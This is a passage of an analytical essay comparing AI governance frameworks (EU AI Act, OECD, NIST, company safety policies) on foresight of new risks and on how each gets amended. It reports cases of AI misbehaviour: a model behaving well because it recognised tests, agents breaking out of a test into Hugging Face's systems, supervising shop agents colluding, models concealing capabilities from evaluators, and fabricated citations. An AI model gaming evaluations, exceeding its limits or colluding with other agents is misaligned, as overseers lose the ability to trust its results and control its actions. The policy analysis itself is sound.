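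In December 2022 EU governments proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that people might use in a high-risk way, with the details to follow. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for "foundation models", its term for models trained on broad data. The final Act is closer to the Parliament's approach, because its chapter on general-purpose models applies to the model itself, whatever its purpose. Developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies partly by training compute, have further duties.

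Purpose becomes relevant again once somebody uses the model. A company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use can become its provider under the Act and take on the provider's duties. The model's developer has to share information that is meant to help the company meet those duties.

The OECD had the same problem with purpose in 2024 and solved it with one phrase about uses outside the intended purpose. That phrase was enough because the OECD was writing a recommendation and didn't have to decide whether the developer or the recruitment firm should check the data.

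### Late standards and postponed duties

The older part of the Act still lacked working tests after the new chapter was added. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to turn requirements such as accuracy and robustness into technical standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and most of the standards were still unfinished at the end of that year. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the law. Without one, it has to decide for itself how much robustness is enough, and the regulator may disagree.

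The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start date to the availability of standards and other support. The law legislators adopted, which took effect on 27 July 2026, instead sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

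The wording of the robustness requirement has not changed, but it will not legally apply to high-risk systems until more than three years after the Act was adopted. The problem is mainly that the detailed standards had never been finished, not that they had gone out of date. Slow committees and political pressure to lighten the burden on companies explain more of the delay than changes in AI do. The delay could still leave the standards outdated, because the experts who began work in 2023 had mostly task-specific systems in mind, and by the end of 2027 many employers may have replaced their sorting tools with agents.

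### Revisions ordered by politicians

In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI framework. No new kind of AI system prompted this change in the topics covered. Fourteen months earlier the OECD, which includes the United States, had added misinformation to its principles because generative AI was making the problem worse.

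NIST has been slow to carry out the instruction. NIST (2026) included the task in slides prepared in March, and its website still described the revised version as in progress in August. No new version seems to have come out since. American companies have therefore had a framework for more than a year that the government has partly rejected but not replaced.

The Generative AI Profile would probably lose more than the parent framework if NIST applied the instruction to both. Specific guidance is easier to use than a general property, but it also gives politicians more to object to. Two of the profile's twelve risks are information integrity, which includes misinformation, and environmental impacts. The parent framework has a category about diversity in the teams that manage AI risk, but its seven characteristics could mostly keep their names.

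In a second instruction, on 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their documents. The order's stated reason, as printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, is the growing capabilities of AI. The newspaper describes the purpose as improving the public's increasingly negative view of the technology.

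The order leaves the legal definition unchanged, so "Super Intelligence" officially means a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. A simple program that scores loan applications would qualify. The president's science adviser must propose a new definition to Congress. Until then, federal guidance uses a different term from state laws and international standards for the same systems, which Mondaq warns could cause legal complications. The order doesn't require changes to older documents. NIST's main web page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the day after the order but still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name.

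### Did the lists last, or did the companions do the work?

The OECD kept all its principles when generative AI arrived, which supports the case for property lists. Dozens of governments had already agreed on principles such as robustness and transparency, and they didn't have to negotiate the whole list again. NIST's profile also built on an existing framework, so a company that already used the framework's four functions could add the profile's new actions to its existing process.

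The other explanation, which fits the evidence on guidance better, is that the words survived because later authors did the difficult work of applying them to new systems. Someone testing a chatbot for validity learns more from NIST's advice on confabulation than from the parent document's definition of accuracy. The parent documents contribute even less to the guidance on agents. Singapore gave its framework for agents a new structure, and the American agencies started from cybersecurity. They would have had less reason to do so if the original lists had provided most of the guidance they needed.

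Both explanations can be true for generative AI, because the property list already covered it and the companion document added guidance. But neutral wording alone doesn't produce companion documents, since someone has to notice each new kind of system and write about it in time. NIST's profile came out about twenty months after ChatGPT, and Singapore's framework for agents came out about a year after agents began to be widely used. In the meantime, companies had little guidance beyond the original properties.

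Companion documents also accumulate, because new ones don't replace the older ones. In Singapore, three frameworks could apply to a company using an agent built on a generative model. The oldest is meant to be technology-neutral, so the company would not learn from it that the framework's advice on human involvement is too coarse for an agent.

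## Testing both kinds of framework on risks that appeared later

NIST and Singapore wrote companion documents because their original lists gave readers too little help with new kinds of AI. The originals may still have contained more than people noticed. In a flyer, the OECD described its 2019 principles as "practical and flexible enough to stand the test of time".

### What counts as foresight

A fair test of this claim is whether a careful reader could have derived a specific duty about the new risk from the text as first issued. If the reader could tell only that the text applied, then it reached the risk but gave no guidance on it.

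It is too easy to say that the word "robustness" covers a new risk. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls for AI systems that "function appropriately", and after any accident somebody can say that the system did not, but by then it is too late to prevent the accident.

Defenders of principles reply that a principle gains its content through interpretation. The EU's expert group similarly wrote in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) that an ethics code "can never function as a substitute for ethical reasoning itself". Constitutional principles also gain content through interpretation, but courts have the authority to settle what they mean. Nobody has that authority over the OECD's principles, so a developer can choose the reading that suits it. And when NIST explains years later what validity means for a chatbot, NIST deserves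 most of the credit. The test therefore allows only interpretation that a reader could have done when the principle was written.

Many people would expect a property list to describe almost any new risk but provide no trigger or measure for it. They would expect a threshold policy to be exact about the dangers it lists but not to cover any others.

The best texts for this test are the European guidelines of April 2019, including the trial checklist, and Anthropic's first policy of September 2023. Anthropic wrote four years later, when ChatGPT was already famous, so its foresight is less impressive. Anyone who searches a long document in 2026, already knowing the risk, will also find relevant sentences that a reader in 2019 might have passed over, so the results are an upper limit on what people would have derived at the time.

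### False statements

In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government. Deloitte had used a language model in preparing the report, which cited academic papers that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

The expert group's requirement of technical robustness includes accuracy, which it described as the ability to make correct judgements, predictions or decisions. The group wrote that a system that cannot avoid occasional errors should be able to "indicate how likely these errors are". A careful reader could infer that a model that writes a reference should also indicate how likely the reference is to exist, and that a model that invents one in a confident tone fails the requirement.

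The clause is less useful for measurement. The group's main example of accuracy was sorting information into the right categories, where a tester can count the mistakes. A tester can also count invented references, but it is harder to decide how many errors a long, partly misleading argument contains. The group also did not say how accurate a system has to be.

Anthropic limited its 2023 policy to large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, caused directly by a model. It left "harms like misinformation, bias, and toxicity" to its other safety work. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) covers autonomy, biological weapons, hacking and machine-learning research, so it also leaves out false statements. Researchers already knew by then that chatbots made things up, so both companies left this problem out by choice. Still, neither document implies any duty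 about invented references.

### Emotional reliance

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be about 1.2 million people.

The European guidelines do surprisingly well on the risk of people becoming attached to AI systems. Under societal well-being, the expert group warned that constant exposure to social AI systems might affect "our social relationships and attachment", as well as people's mental health, and said developers must monitor these effects. The trial checklist goes further by requiring a team whose system talks to people to say whether it has assessed if the system "encourages humans to develop attachment and empathy" towards it. The team also has to make clear to users that the system only simulates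 social interaction and has no feelings.

The expert group wrote these specific duties more than three years before ChatGPT, probably because it was thinking about robots. Its draft listed attachment as one result of confusing people with machines, in a passage that goes on to recommend ethical assessment of humanoid robots. The main gap is again the lack of a measure. A team could answer the question honestly and find that some users were attached, but not know whether that was too many.

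The OECD's principles set a much weaker duty. The transparency principle asked developers to "make stakeholders aware of their interactions with AI systems". This protects people who mistake a chatbot for a human, but does little for someone who knows it is a machine and has come to depend on it anyway.

Anthropic excluded "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role" from its 2023 policy, though it called them important in a footnote. Emotional reliance seems to fall under this exclusion because the harm builds up slowly across many users. OpenAI's old persuasion category comes closer to covering it, but a person can depend on a chatbot without being persuaded of anything.

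### Models that recognise a test

In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, Anthropic reported that the model often said it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed some of the internal activity linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Its good results had therefore come partly from recognising that it was being tested.

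The closest property in the European guidelines is reproducibility, which the expert group defined as whether an AI experiment "exhibits the same behaviour when repeated under the same conditions". A model that behaves well because it recognises a test will do so every time someone repeats the test, so its results are reproducible but still misleading.

The group did better elsewhere in the guidelines. It wrote that some failures may appear only when a system works on "sufficiently realistic data", and that developers should monitor a model during both training and deployment. A careful reader could infer that tests should be realistic. Realistic tests and monitoring after release would both help against a model that recognises tests. But the group was thinking of systems that break under unfamiliar conditions, and nothing in the text would have led a reader to check whether a model could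 tell a test from real use.

In 2023, Anthropic warned that a misaligned model at its fourth safety level might be aware enough "to conceal its capabilities under certain testing regimes". In a later passage, it added that evaluators should consider whether such a model could systematically undermine the evaluation. These warnings are unexpected in a threshold policy, since Anthropic had not set a threshold for hiding from a test.

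Anthropic gave little guidance on this, though, and no method for detecting concealment. The second passage comes from a section of early guesses about the fourth level, which Anthropic said would probably change a lot. Its detailed testing instructions deal with a simpler problem, in which a model refuses a dangerous task it could do because it was trained to be harmless. Anthropic's remedy was to test a version trained to be as helpful as possible. That works on a model that refuses openly, but a model that hides its ability might also hide it in the helpful version.

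Google DeepMind postponed the whole subject, as it left misaligned AI to future versions of its framework.

### Agents outside their limits

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond the test that OpenAI had set them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A reader of the European guidelines could have derived several precautions against this. The expert group suggested writing a "white list" of behaviours that a system should always follow and a "black list" of ones it should never carry out, and said that a separate process could monitor whether the system keeps to them. It also suggested that, as a fallback, a system in difficulty might ask a human operator before continuing.

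This is close to what American agencies recommended for agents in October 2026. The expert group offered its lists as one possible method and did not specify which systems need them. It did give a rough rule that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more extensive testing and stricter governance it needs. A reader could apply that rule to an agent that works alone for hours.

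Anthropic's 2023 policy is at least as specific. For models at the third safety level, the company promised to log all outputs from internal use, including training and testing, and keep the logs for at least 30 days. It would monitor them for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions" and respond promptly to alarms. An auditor could check most of this. But like the safeguards in OpenAI's later framework, the duty depended on the model's level, so a model could go unmonitored if its developer underestimated its capabilities.

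The policy also contains an early sign of how containment would fail. In one of Anthropic's example tests, a model working from a machine with an internet connection has to write a simple worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, and let it spread across a small network of poorly protected machines. Anthropic described how to judge whether the worm had spread, but the only barrier it listed to keep the worm inside the network was an instruction telling the model not to spread beyond it. The tasks were placeholders, and the staff running them might well have added another barrier.

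In 2024, Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for autonomy but defined the danger as misuse. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone misusing them. Google's framework does include automated logging of large-scale internal use at one of its higher levels of safeguards, but the logging is meant to protect against staff who get access to a capability they should not have. A developer that followed the framework might still have caught an agent breaking out.

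### Many agents acting together

Anthropic let a Claude agent run a small shop in its office. In a second phase, which it described in December 2025, it added another agent as the shop's chief executive, partly to stop the first from giving away too much. The chief executive usually approved generous deals it should have refused, and the two agents sometimes chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence". Both were versions of the same model, so the supervisor probably shared many of the weaknesses it was meant to correct. The attack on Hugging Face, in which several agents took part, is a more serious example.

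The expert group's robustness requirement extends to "the presence of other agents (human and artificial)" that may interact with a system adversarially. But the two agents in the shop failed because they agreed with each other, not because they were adversaries.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with the same aim fail to work together, while in collusion they cooperate in a way that harms others. The European clause fits conflict but not the other two. A reader could have derived from the clause a duty to test a system against hostile agents, but such tests would not have revealed the trouble in the shop.

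Anthropic again described the risk in 2023, warning that the abilities of "a large collection of models working together" could be hard to predict. It repeated the point in its guesses about the fourth level but proposed no test, so a reader would have known about the problem but not what to do about it.

Part of the difficulty is that capability thresholds in the early policies apply to individual models. A hundred copies of a model might carry out an attack that one copy could not, while each copy stays below the threshold. A developer could test the whole group as one way of using the model, but none of the early thresholds required this. When the agents come from different companies, no single developer can test the group.

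### How far the expected pattern holds

| Risk | EU guidelines (2019): reach | EU guidelines: guidance | Anthropic (2023): reach | Anthropic: guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Yes | Partly: show how likely errors are | No | No |
| Emotional reliance | Yes | Yes: assess attachment, make clear that the interaction is simulated | No | No |
| Recognising a test | Partly | Partly: realistic tests, monitoring after release | Yes | Little: consider whether the model can undermine the test |
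| Acting outside limits | Yes | Yes: lists of allowed and banned behaviour, separate monitoring | Yes | Yes: log and monitor internal use |
| Many agents together | Partly: hostile agents only | No | Yes | No |

The expected pattern fits Anthropic fairly well in the first two rows, since its policy doesn't cover harms short of catastrophe. It fails in the other three, where Anthropic's policy did apply. In the last row, Anthropic was the one that named a risk but had no way to measure it.

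The European guidelines also break the pattern, because they contain more usable duties than you would expect from a list of broad properties. These duties come from the checklist, the discussion of methods and the short explanations, where the group wrote about particular things such as machines that imitate friendship, rather than from the names of the seven requirements. The OECD principles, which were published without a checklist, cover a similar range of risks but give very little guidance. So the European group anticipated new risks better in the concrete parts of its text than in the neutral headings, even though concrete details usually go out of date first.

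Likewise, none of the five risks would by itself have brought a model to one of the thresholds in Anthropic's 2023 policy. The useful passages either describe safeguards or guess about future models. Anthropic had good reasons for later rewriting the policy to commit only to what it could specify, but a policy limited in this way has less room for such warnings.

The pattern holds only for measures. The expert group did not give a number or a stopping point in any of the five cases. Anthropic gave one number, the 30 days for keeping logs, but this does not set a limit on misbehaviour.

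### The expert group on self-improving AI

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence also considered a danger that later became central to threshold policies. Its December 2018 draft included a short section on possible longer-term concerns, which named artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and "Unsupervised Recursively Self-Improving" general AI. In a footnote on the last of these, the group explained that an AI that develops a more powerful successor might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had carefully built those values in, because nothing guarantees that its goals survive the process.

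The group thought such scenarios might be very unlikely but that some could cause very great harm. It recommended investing in research to reduce the uncertainty. Its members could not agree on the section, which they described as "highly controversial", and they asked the public for comments.

The final text of April 2019 still has a passage on longer-term concerns, but the group removed the mention of self-improving AI and the explanation of how it might go wrong. In a new footnote, it listed general AI, superintelligence and a few other examples, and said that many people consider them unrealistic. It kept the argument that rare and extreme events deserve attention, and called for "regular assessments" of these topics. The group did not decide who should carry out the assessments or how often.

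The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. In his 2019 newspaper article *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he wrote that the list had included AI that people can no longer understand and control, and that resistance from industry and others in the group had reduced the red lines to mere concerns. This is one participant's account, but it fits the changes between the two texts, where the version with broader agreement did less to anticipate later risks.

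The draft would have covered AI that speeds up AI research, but the final text covers it only partly. Neither gives much guidance. The draft says that research in this area should meet safety conditions but doesn't name any. Both versions also assume that AI works in a single field and needs expert engineers to specify its targets precisely. That was a fair description of AI in 2018, but it made the danger look more remote than it was.

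The first threshold policies cover this risk better, though they were written with five more years of evidence. In 2024 Google DeepMind set one level at a model that could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. It set a second at a model that could automate the whole process at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Anthropic's 2023 guesses about the fourth level included a model that would be a "massive boost" to a malicious AI programme if stolen.

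Both companies were mainly worried about what other people might do with the model. In October 2024, Anthropic gave as a reason for its threshold that a developer's own research might advance faster than its safety work, which is closer to the concern in the European draft. The draft covered the whole process of self-improvement, whereas the early threshold policies had better measures for a narrower version of it.

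### Planning for dangers nobody has listed

A policy can also require its author to look for new dangers, as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) did. Aleksander Madry, who led the work, said in a statement on US senator Chuck Schumer's website that OpenAI had a dedicated workstream for "unknown unknowns", alongside persuasion, hacking, weapons and model autonomy. He defined these as "risks that we might not yet realize we should be tracking".

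OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* describes a public competition to find less obvious concerns, with $25,000 in credits for each of up to ten winners. The competition was about preventing catastrophic misuse, so it was unlikely to identify emotional reliance or models recognising when they are being tested, neither of which involves a malicious user.

When OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, it removed the explicit mention of unknown unknowns. The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that OpenAI's new method is to revise the framework once such risks become known, while the old category was meant to take them seriously before anyone had identified them. OpenAI's new criteria strengthen this objection, because they require that OpenAI be able to test for a risk, and it cannot test for one that nobody has identified.

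On the other hand, the old workstream required its staff to search for risks but gave them no specific duty about any of the five. OpenAI also added sandbagging to its research list in the same revision that dropped the category, so it was evidently still finding new risks. A standing duty to search is valuable because somebody has to spend time on it even in a year when nothing has gone wrong. The European call for regular assessments had the same purpose but came with no staff or budget.

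### Can principles anticipate anything?

In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt compared AI ethics with medical ethics, which also relies on a few broad principles. He argued that those principles work in medicine because the medical profession supports them. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and owe the patient formal duties. They also have long-standing professional norms, established methods for turning principles into decisions, and courts and licensing boards that hold them to account. AI developers had none of these to the same degree. Mittelstadt also warned that people can agree on a word such as "fairness" while disagreeing deeply about what it requires.

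The five cases support Mittelstadt on methods. The European guidelines were useful where the expert group had described a method, but offered very little guidance where it had only named a property. The cases also count against the stronger view that such documents are empty. A company that had worked through the trial checklist in 2019 would have had to think about emotional attachment before it released a chatbot. Whether a company used the checklist depended on the other factors Mittelstadt compares, mainly accountability.

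Elizabeth Seger defends principles differently in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). She accepts much of the complaint that they are a poor starting point for writing rules, but argues that their main value is their influence on the culture of AI research, where they can change what developers regard as normal and responsible. On this view, the coverage test doesn't measure what matters most about principles. A researcher who has absorbed the idea that AI should not harm users' well-being may notice emotional reliance early, without deriving a duty to look for it from any clause.

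This may be true, but it is hard to check. If it is true, developers with a strong culture of this kind should find new risks sooner than others, but a test would have to separate the effect of the principles from the effects of staff, money and public pressure. The claim also doesn't favour property lists in particular, since a threshold policy can change a company's culture too.

Researchers measuring trustworthiness have had to decide for themselves what the properties mean for a language model. *TrustLLM* (2024), a study of 16 such models, proposes eight dimensions of trustworthiness. Several, such as fairness, privacy and robustness, also appear in the 2019 lists. The first dimension, truthfulness, is not one of the seven European requirements. It covers invented facts and a model's tendency to agree with its user, so fluent false statements have their own heading instead of falling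 under accuracy.

The *TrustLLM* benchmark covers six of the eight dimensions and leaves out transparency and accountability. These two depend largely on what the developer discloses and who is responsible for mistakes, so a tester can't measure them by questioning a model. The tests also deal mostly with written answers, so they would reveal little about an agent that answers questions well but deletes a database when given a task, or about failures that occur only when two agents that passed individually work together.

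## Who can amend a framework, how fast, and in which direction

None of the early texts gave good guidance on all five of the later risks, so somebody had to amend or add to each text. A company's board can amend its framework in an afternoon, whereas the OECD needs its member governments to agree. But if a framework is easy to amend when it has a gap, dropping a commitment from it is usually just as easy.

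### Who has to agree

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record the differences in its changelog. Outsiders can therefore see what changed, but they may first learn of a change on the day it takes effect, when it is too late to object.

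The Trust can't veto an amendment, but according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), it appoints four of the seven directors who vote on one, and the founders effectively control the other three seats. The founders could dissolve the Trust if all seven of them and a majority of the voting shareholders agreed. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might use this route to win a dispute over delaying a model. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so the board that decides on the safety policy now also has to consider the share price.

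At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

The OECD's Council adopts and amends recommendations by agreement among its member countries, so a single government can hold up a change. This slows improvements but also protects the text from a government that wants to weaken it. Under the 2019 recommendation, an OECD committee had to report within five years on how the recommendation was working.

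NIST can rewrite its framework without a vote, although it normally publishes drafts for comment. In 2023 it expected to hold a formal review with public input by 2028. Because NIST is a US government agency, the White House can order a revision at any time, as it did in July 2025.

Changing the main text of the EU's AI Act takes a new law. The European Commission can amend some of the annexes through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. It can rewrite its own guidelines alone.

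Legislators also restricted the direction of some delegated changes. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets the Commission add a use to the high-risk list if it falls in one of the list's existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already on the list. The Commission can remove a use only if it no longer poses significant risks and the removal doesn't lower the overall level of protection.

Anthropic's policy has no such rule, but Anthropic has a softer one for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals published alongside the policy. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company can't reach it.

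### Revision rates and lags

The average gap between revisions is the number of days from the first version to the latest known revision, divided by the number of revisions.

| Text | Period | Days | Revisions | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | 19 September 2023 to 8 July 2026 | 1,023 | 8 | 128 days |
| Google DeepMind's framework | 17 May 2024 to 17 April 2026 | 700 | 3 | 233 days |
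| OpenAI's framework | 18 December 2023 to 15 April 2025 | 484 | 1 | 484 days |
| OECD recommendation | 22 May 2019 to 3 May 2024 | 1,808 | 2 | 904 days |
| NIST framework | 26 January 2023 to 1 December 2026 | 1,405 | 0 | No revision yet |

Anthropic's revisions have become more frequent, which its average doesn't show. The first four took 889 days, or one every 222 days, which is close to Google's rate. The next four took 134 days, or one every 34 days. Those four amended the February 2026 rewrite and each changed much less than the rewrite did, but all revisions count equally in the average.

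The result also depends on the end date. OpenAI first revised its framework after 484 days and had apparently not revised it again by 1 December 2026, 595 days later, so it had made one revision in 1,079 days.

Lags show how long authors took to respond to a particular event. These start from the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

| Response | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| OECD's new definition of AI | 8 November 2023 | 343 days |
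| OECD's revised principles | 3 May 2024 | 520 days |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | 26 July 2024 | 604 days |
| EU duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 976 days |

OpenAI responded more quickly to reasoning models. It released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and cited advances in reasoning when it rewrote its framework 215 days later. It had an advantage because it knew about the model before anyone else did.

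A lag between an event and a response doesn't show that the event caused the response. The OECD adopted its revised principles 19 days before the five-year deadline for its report on the 2019 text. ChatGPT clearly influenced their content, but a revision might have come at about that time anyway.

Revision rates don't show which text lasted best. Anthropic needs only its own board's approval to make a change, so you would expect it to revise more often than the OECD even if both texts aged at the same speed. A text can also go unrevised because it still works or because nobody relies on it. NIST's framework is unrevised for a different reason. The White House has ordered a revision, but NIST hasn't finished it.

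### What each Anthropic revision tightened and loosened

Sorting Anthropic's revisions by direction says more about them than counting them.

| Version | Main tightening | Main loosening |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for AI research added | Fixed testing rules and the self-replication trigger dropped |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Second weapons threshold added | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
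| 2.2, May 2025 | None | Security has to stop fewer kinds of insider |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk reports and Roadmap required | Pause commitment and lower AI research threshold dropped |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Faster progress alone can meet the AI research threshold | None |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Trust can request outside review and approves the reviewers | None |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New weapons as destructive as COVID-19 count, not only far worse ones | Significant help is no longer enough to reach that threshold |
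| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a report | Steady progress excluded from the AI research threshold, and fewer staff see full reports |

Five of the eight revisions moved in both directions, so "stricter" or "weaker" would be a poor description of most of them.

Anthropic loosened some rules just before or just after they became burdensome. When it published version 2.0, it admitted to four shortfalls under the first policy. It had finished a round of tests three days late, left basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities out of some tests, replaced placeholder tasks without clear authority, and, in one field, not designed its tests to establish the required sixfold buffer. The new version doubled the testing interval and dropped the buffer. Anthropic was open about this and had sensible reasons for both changes, but they moved the rules closer to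 its existing practice.

Anthropic made the change in version 2.2, the same month it first activated its ASL-3 protections. It gave a reason that outsiders can at least assess. It argued that the danger at that level came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee.

The lower AI research threshold, for models that could replace an entry-level researcher, is a harder case. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed this threshold. Fourteen days later, it replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Much of the analysis continued, because Anthropic published a report on sabotage by its newest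 model between those dates and now publishes regular risk reports. But it is no longer committed to explaining how it has reduced those risks to an acceptable level when a model crosses the lower threshold.

### The dropped pause commitment

The most disputed change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the commitment that opened its old policy, not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many people had understood this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. At the same time, Anthropic moved most of the demanding safeguards into its recommendations for the whole industry.

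Anthropic defends this change by pointing to a collective action problem. The old policy aimed to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models low, regardless of what other companies did. But a company that paused alone would let less careful companies set the pace, and would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The world might then be less safe than if the company had continued.

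Anthropic attributed its policy change to inconclusive tests, the difficulty of providing the strongest safeguards alone, and an American political climate that had turned against regulation. GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a bad incentive, because admitting that a model had reached a high threshold could have forced it to pause.

The argument depends on what a pause would change. If rivals would build the same models at the same speed whether or not Anthropic paused, a pause would remove the risk from Anthropic's models but reduce Anthropic's influence. If customers and researchers moved to less careful companies, a pause could increase the total risk. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

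Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in the personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some readers to be upset that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast". He replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

GovAI traces through the old texts how Anthropic's warnings that it might loosen its restrictions became broader over time. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to do so only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of its framework required only that another developer be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised that in that case it would also press the US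 government to act.

Anthropic had already made its commitment much more conditional in October 2024, sixteen months before the rewrite. But it left this out of its changelog, which described the "most notable changes" in that version, and wrote there that it was maintaining the commitment. This slightly weakens Karnofsky's defence because, although the warning was public, readers had some excuse for missing it.

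Critics think a conditional promise was still worth having. GovAI says the old commitment made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. An actual pause would also have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. If Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable in a risk report and then justifies a release, that probably won't have the same effect. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and reports that some people have lost trust in Anthropic's promises.

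GovAI started out fairly negative and became more positive. In its view, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the commitment and fallen behind when it paused. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that the extra risk from its own models was small. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, which GovAI prefers because it is honest. GovAI still thinks Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

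The case for honesty is good if Anthropic would never have kept the promise. But whether a company keeps a promise depends partly on the consequences of breaking it, and a written commitment makes those consequences worse. This is true even though Anthropic could always amend the policy, as Karnofsky points out, because it had to do so publicly. Anthropic faced some of those consequences in February, when people complained.

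Anthropic's later conduct complicates the argument. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). It also said it would delay its next training run beyond January if its safety and security weren't good enough by then (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026).

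This is close to the kind of unilateral pause that Anthropic had declined to promise nine months earlier. The immediate cost seems to have been small, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 9% that day, according to a CNBC figure cited in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Investors might have reacted less favorably to a six-month pause.

The condition for resuming in January is also a commitment of the old type, but it comes from an announcement, not the policy. Amodei makes a broader commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. Anthropic can change a promise made in an essay without getting board approval or listing the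 change in a changelog.

### Adjusting to rivals

OpenAI kept its stricter requirements and relies on a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must stay more protective than that developer.

The need for confirmation makes this narrower than Anthropic's 2024 exception, which could apply when a rival was merely on track to pass a threshold. The last condition also helps by stopping OpenAI from matching the least careful company, but it allows OpenAI to be only slightly better than that company. OpenAI also makes the comparison itself, although it has promised to share supporting information.

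OpenAI must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, but this condition is weaker than it looks because small increases add up. Suppose the first unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by one percentage point, and each later one adds 0.2 points because attackers already have an alternative. If four more companies each released such a model, each could truthfully call its contribution small, but the total increase would be 1.8 points.

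GovAI explains that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did less, but its current policy starts from modest safeguards and adds more if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it is clearly better and costs no more to implement, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

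If every leading company were careful, both policies would lead to strong safeguards. But if one is careless, OpenAI's requirements stay in force unless it decides to use the exception, while Anthropic's extra requirements may never apply. OpenAI's approach is better for accountability because the company can't relax its safeguards under this clause without saying so.

### Are property lists harder to weaken?

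The property lists look steady by comparison. The OECD has kept all its principles since 2019, and changing them requires consensus among governments, which is harder to get than a vote of Anthropic's board. Governments still agreed in 2024 to weaken the OECD's transparency principle by limiting the duty to explain outputs to cases where this is feasible and useful.

The property lists also contain less that anyone would want to remove. The OECD's robustness principle has no deadline, no test and no point at which a developer must stop, so a company that finds it inconvenient can choose an interpretation that is easy to meet instead of asking for an amendment. Anthropic had to change its text publicly because the wording was clear enough to constrain what the company could do.

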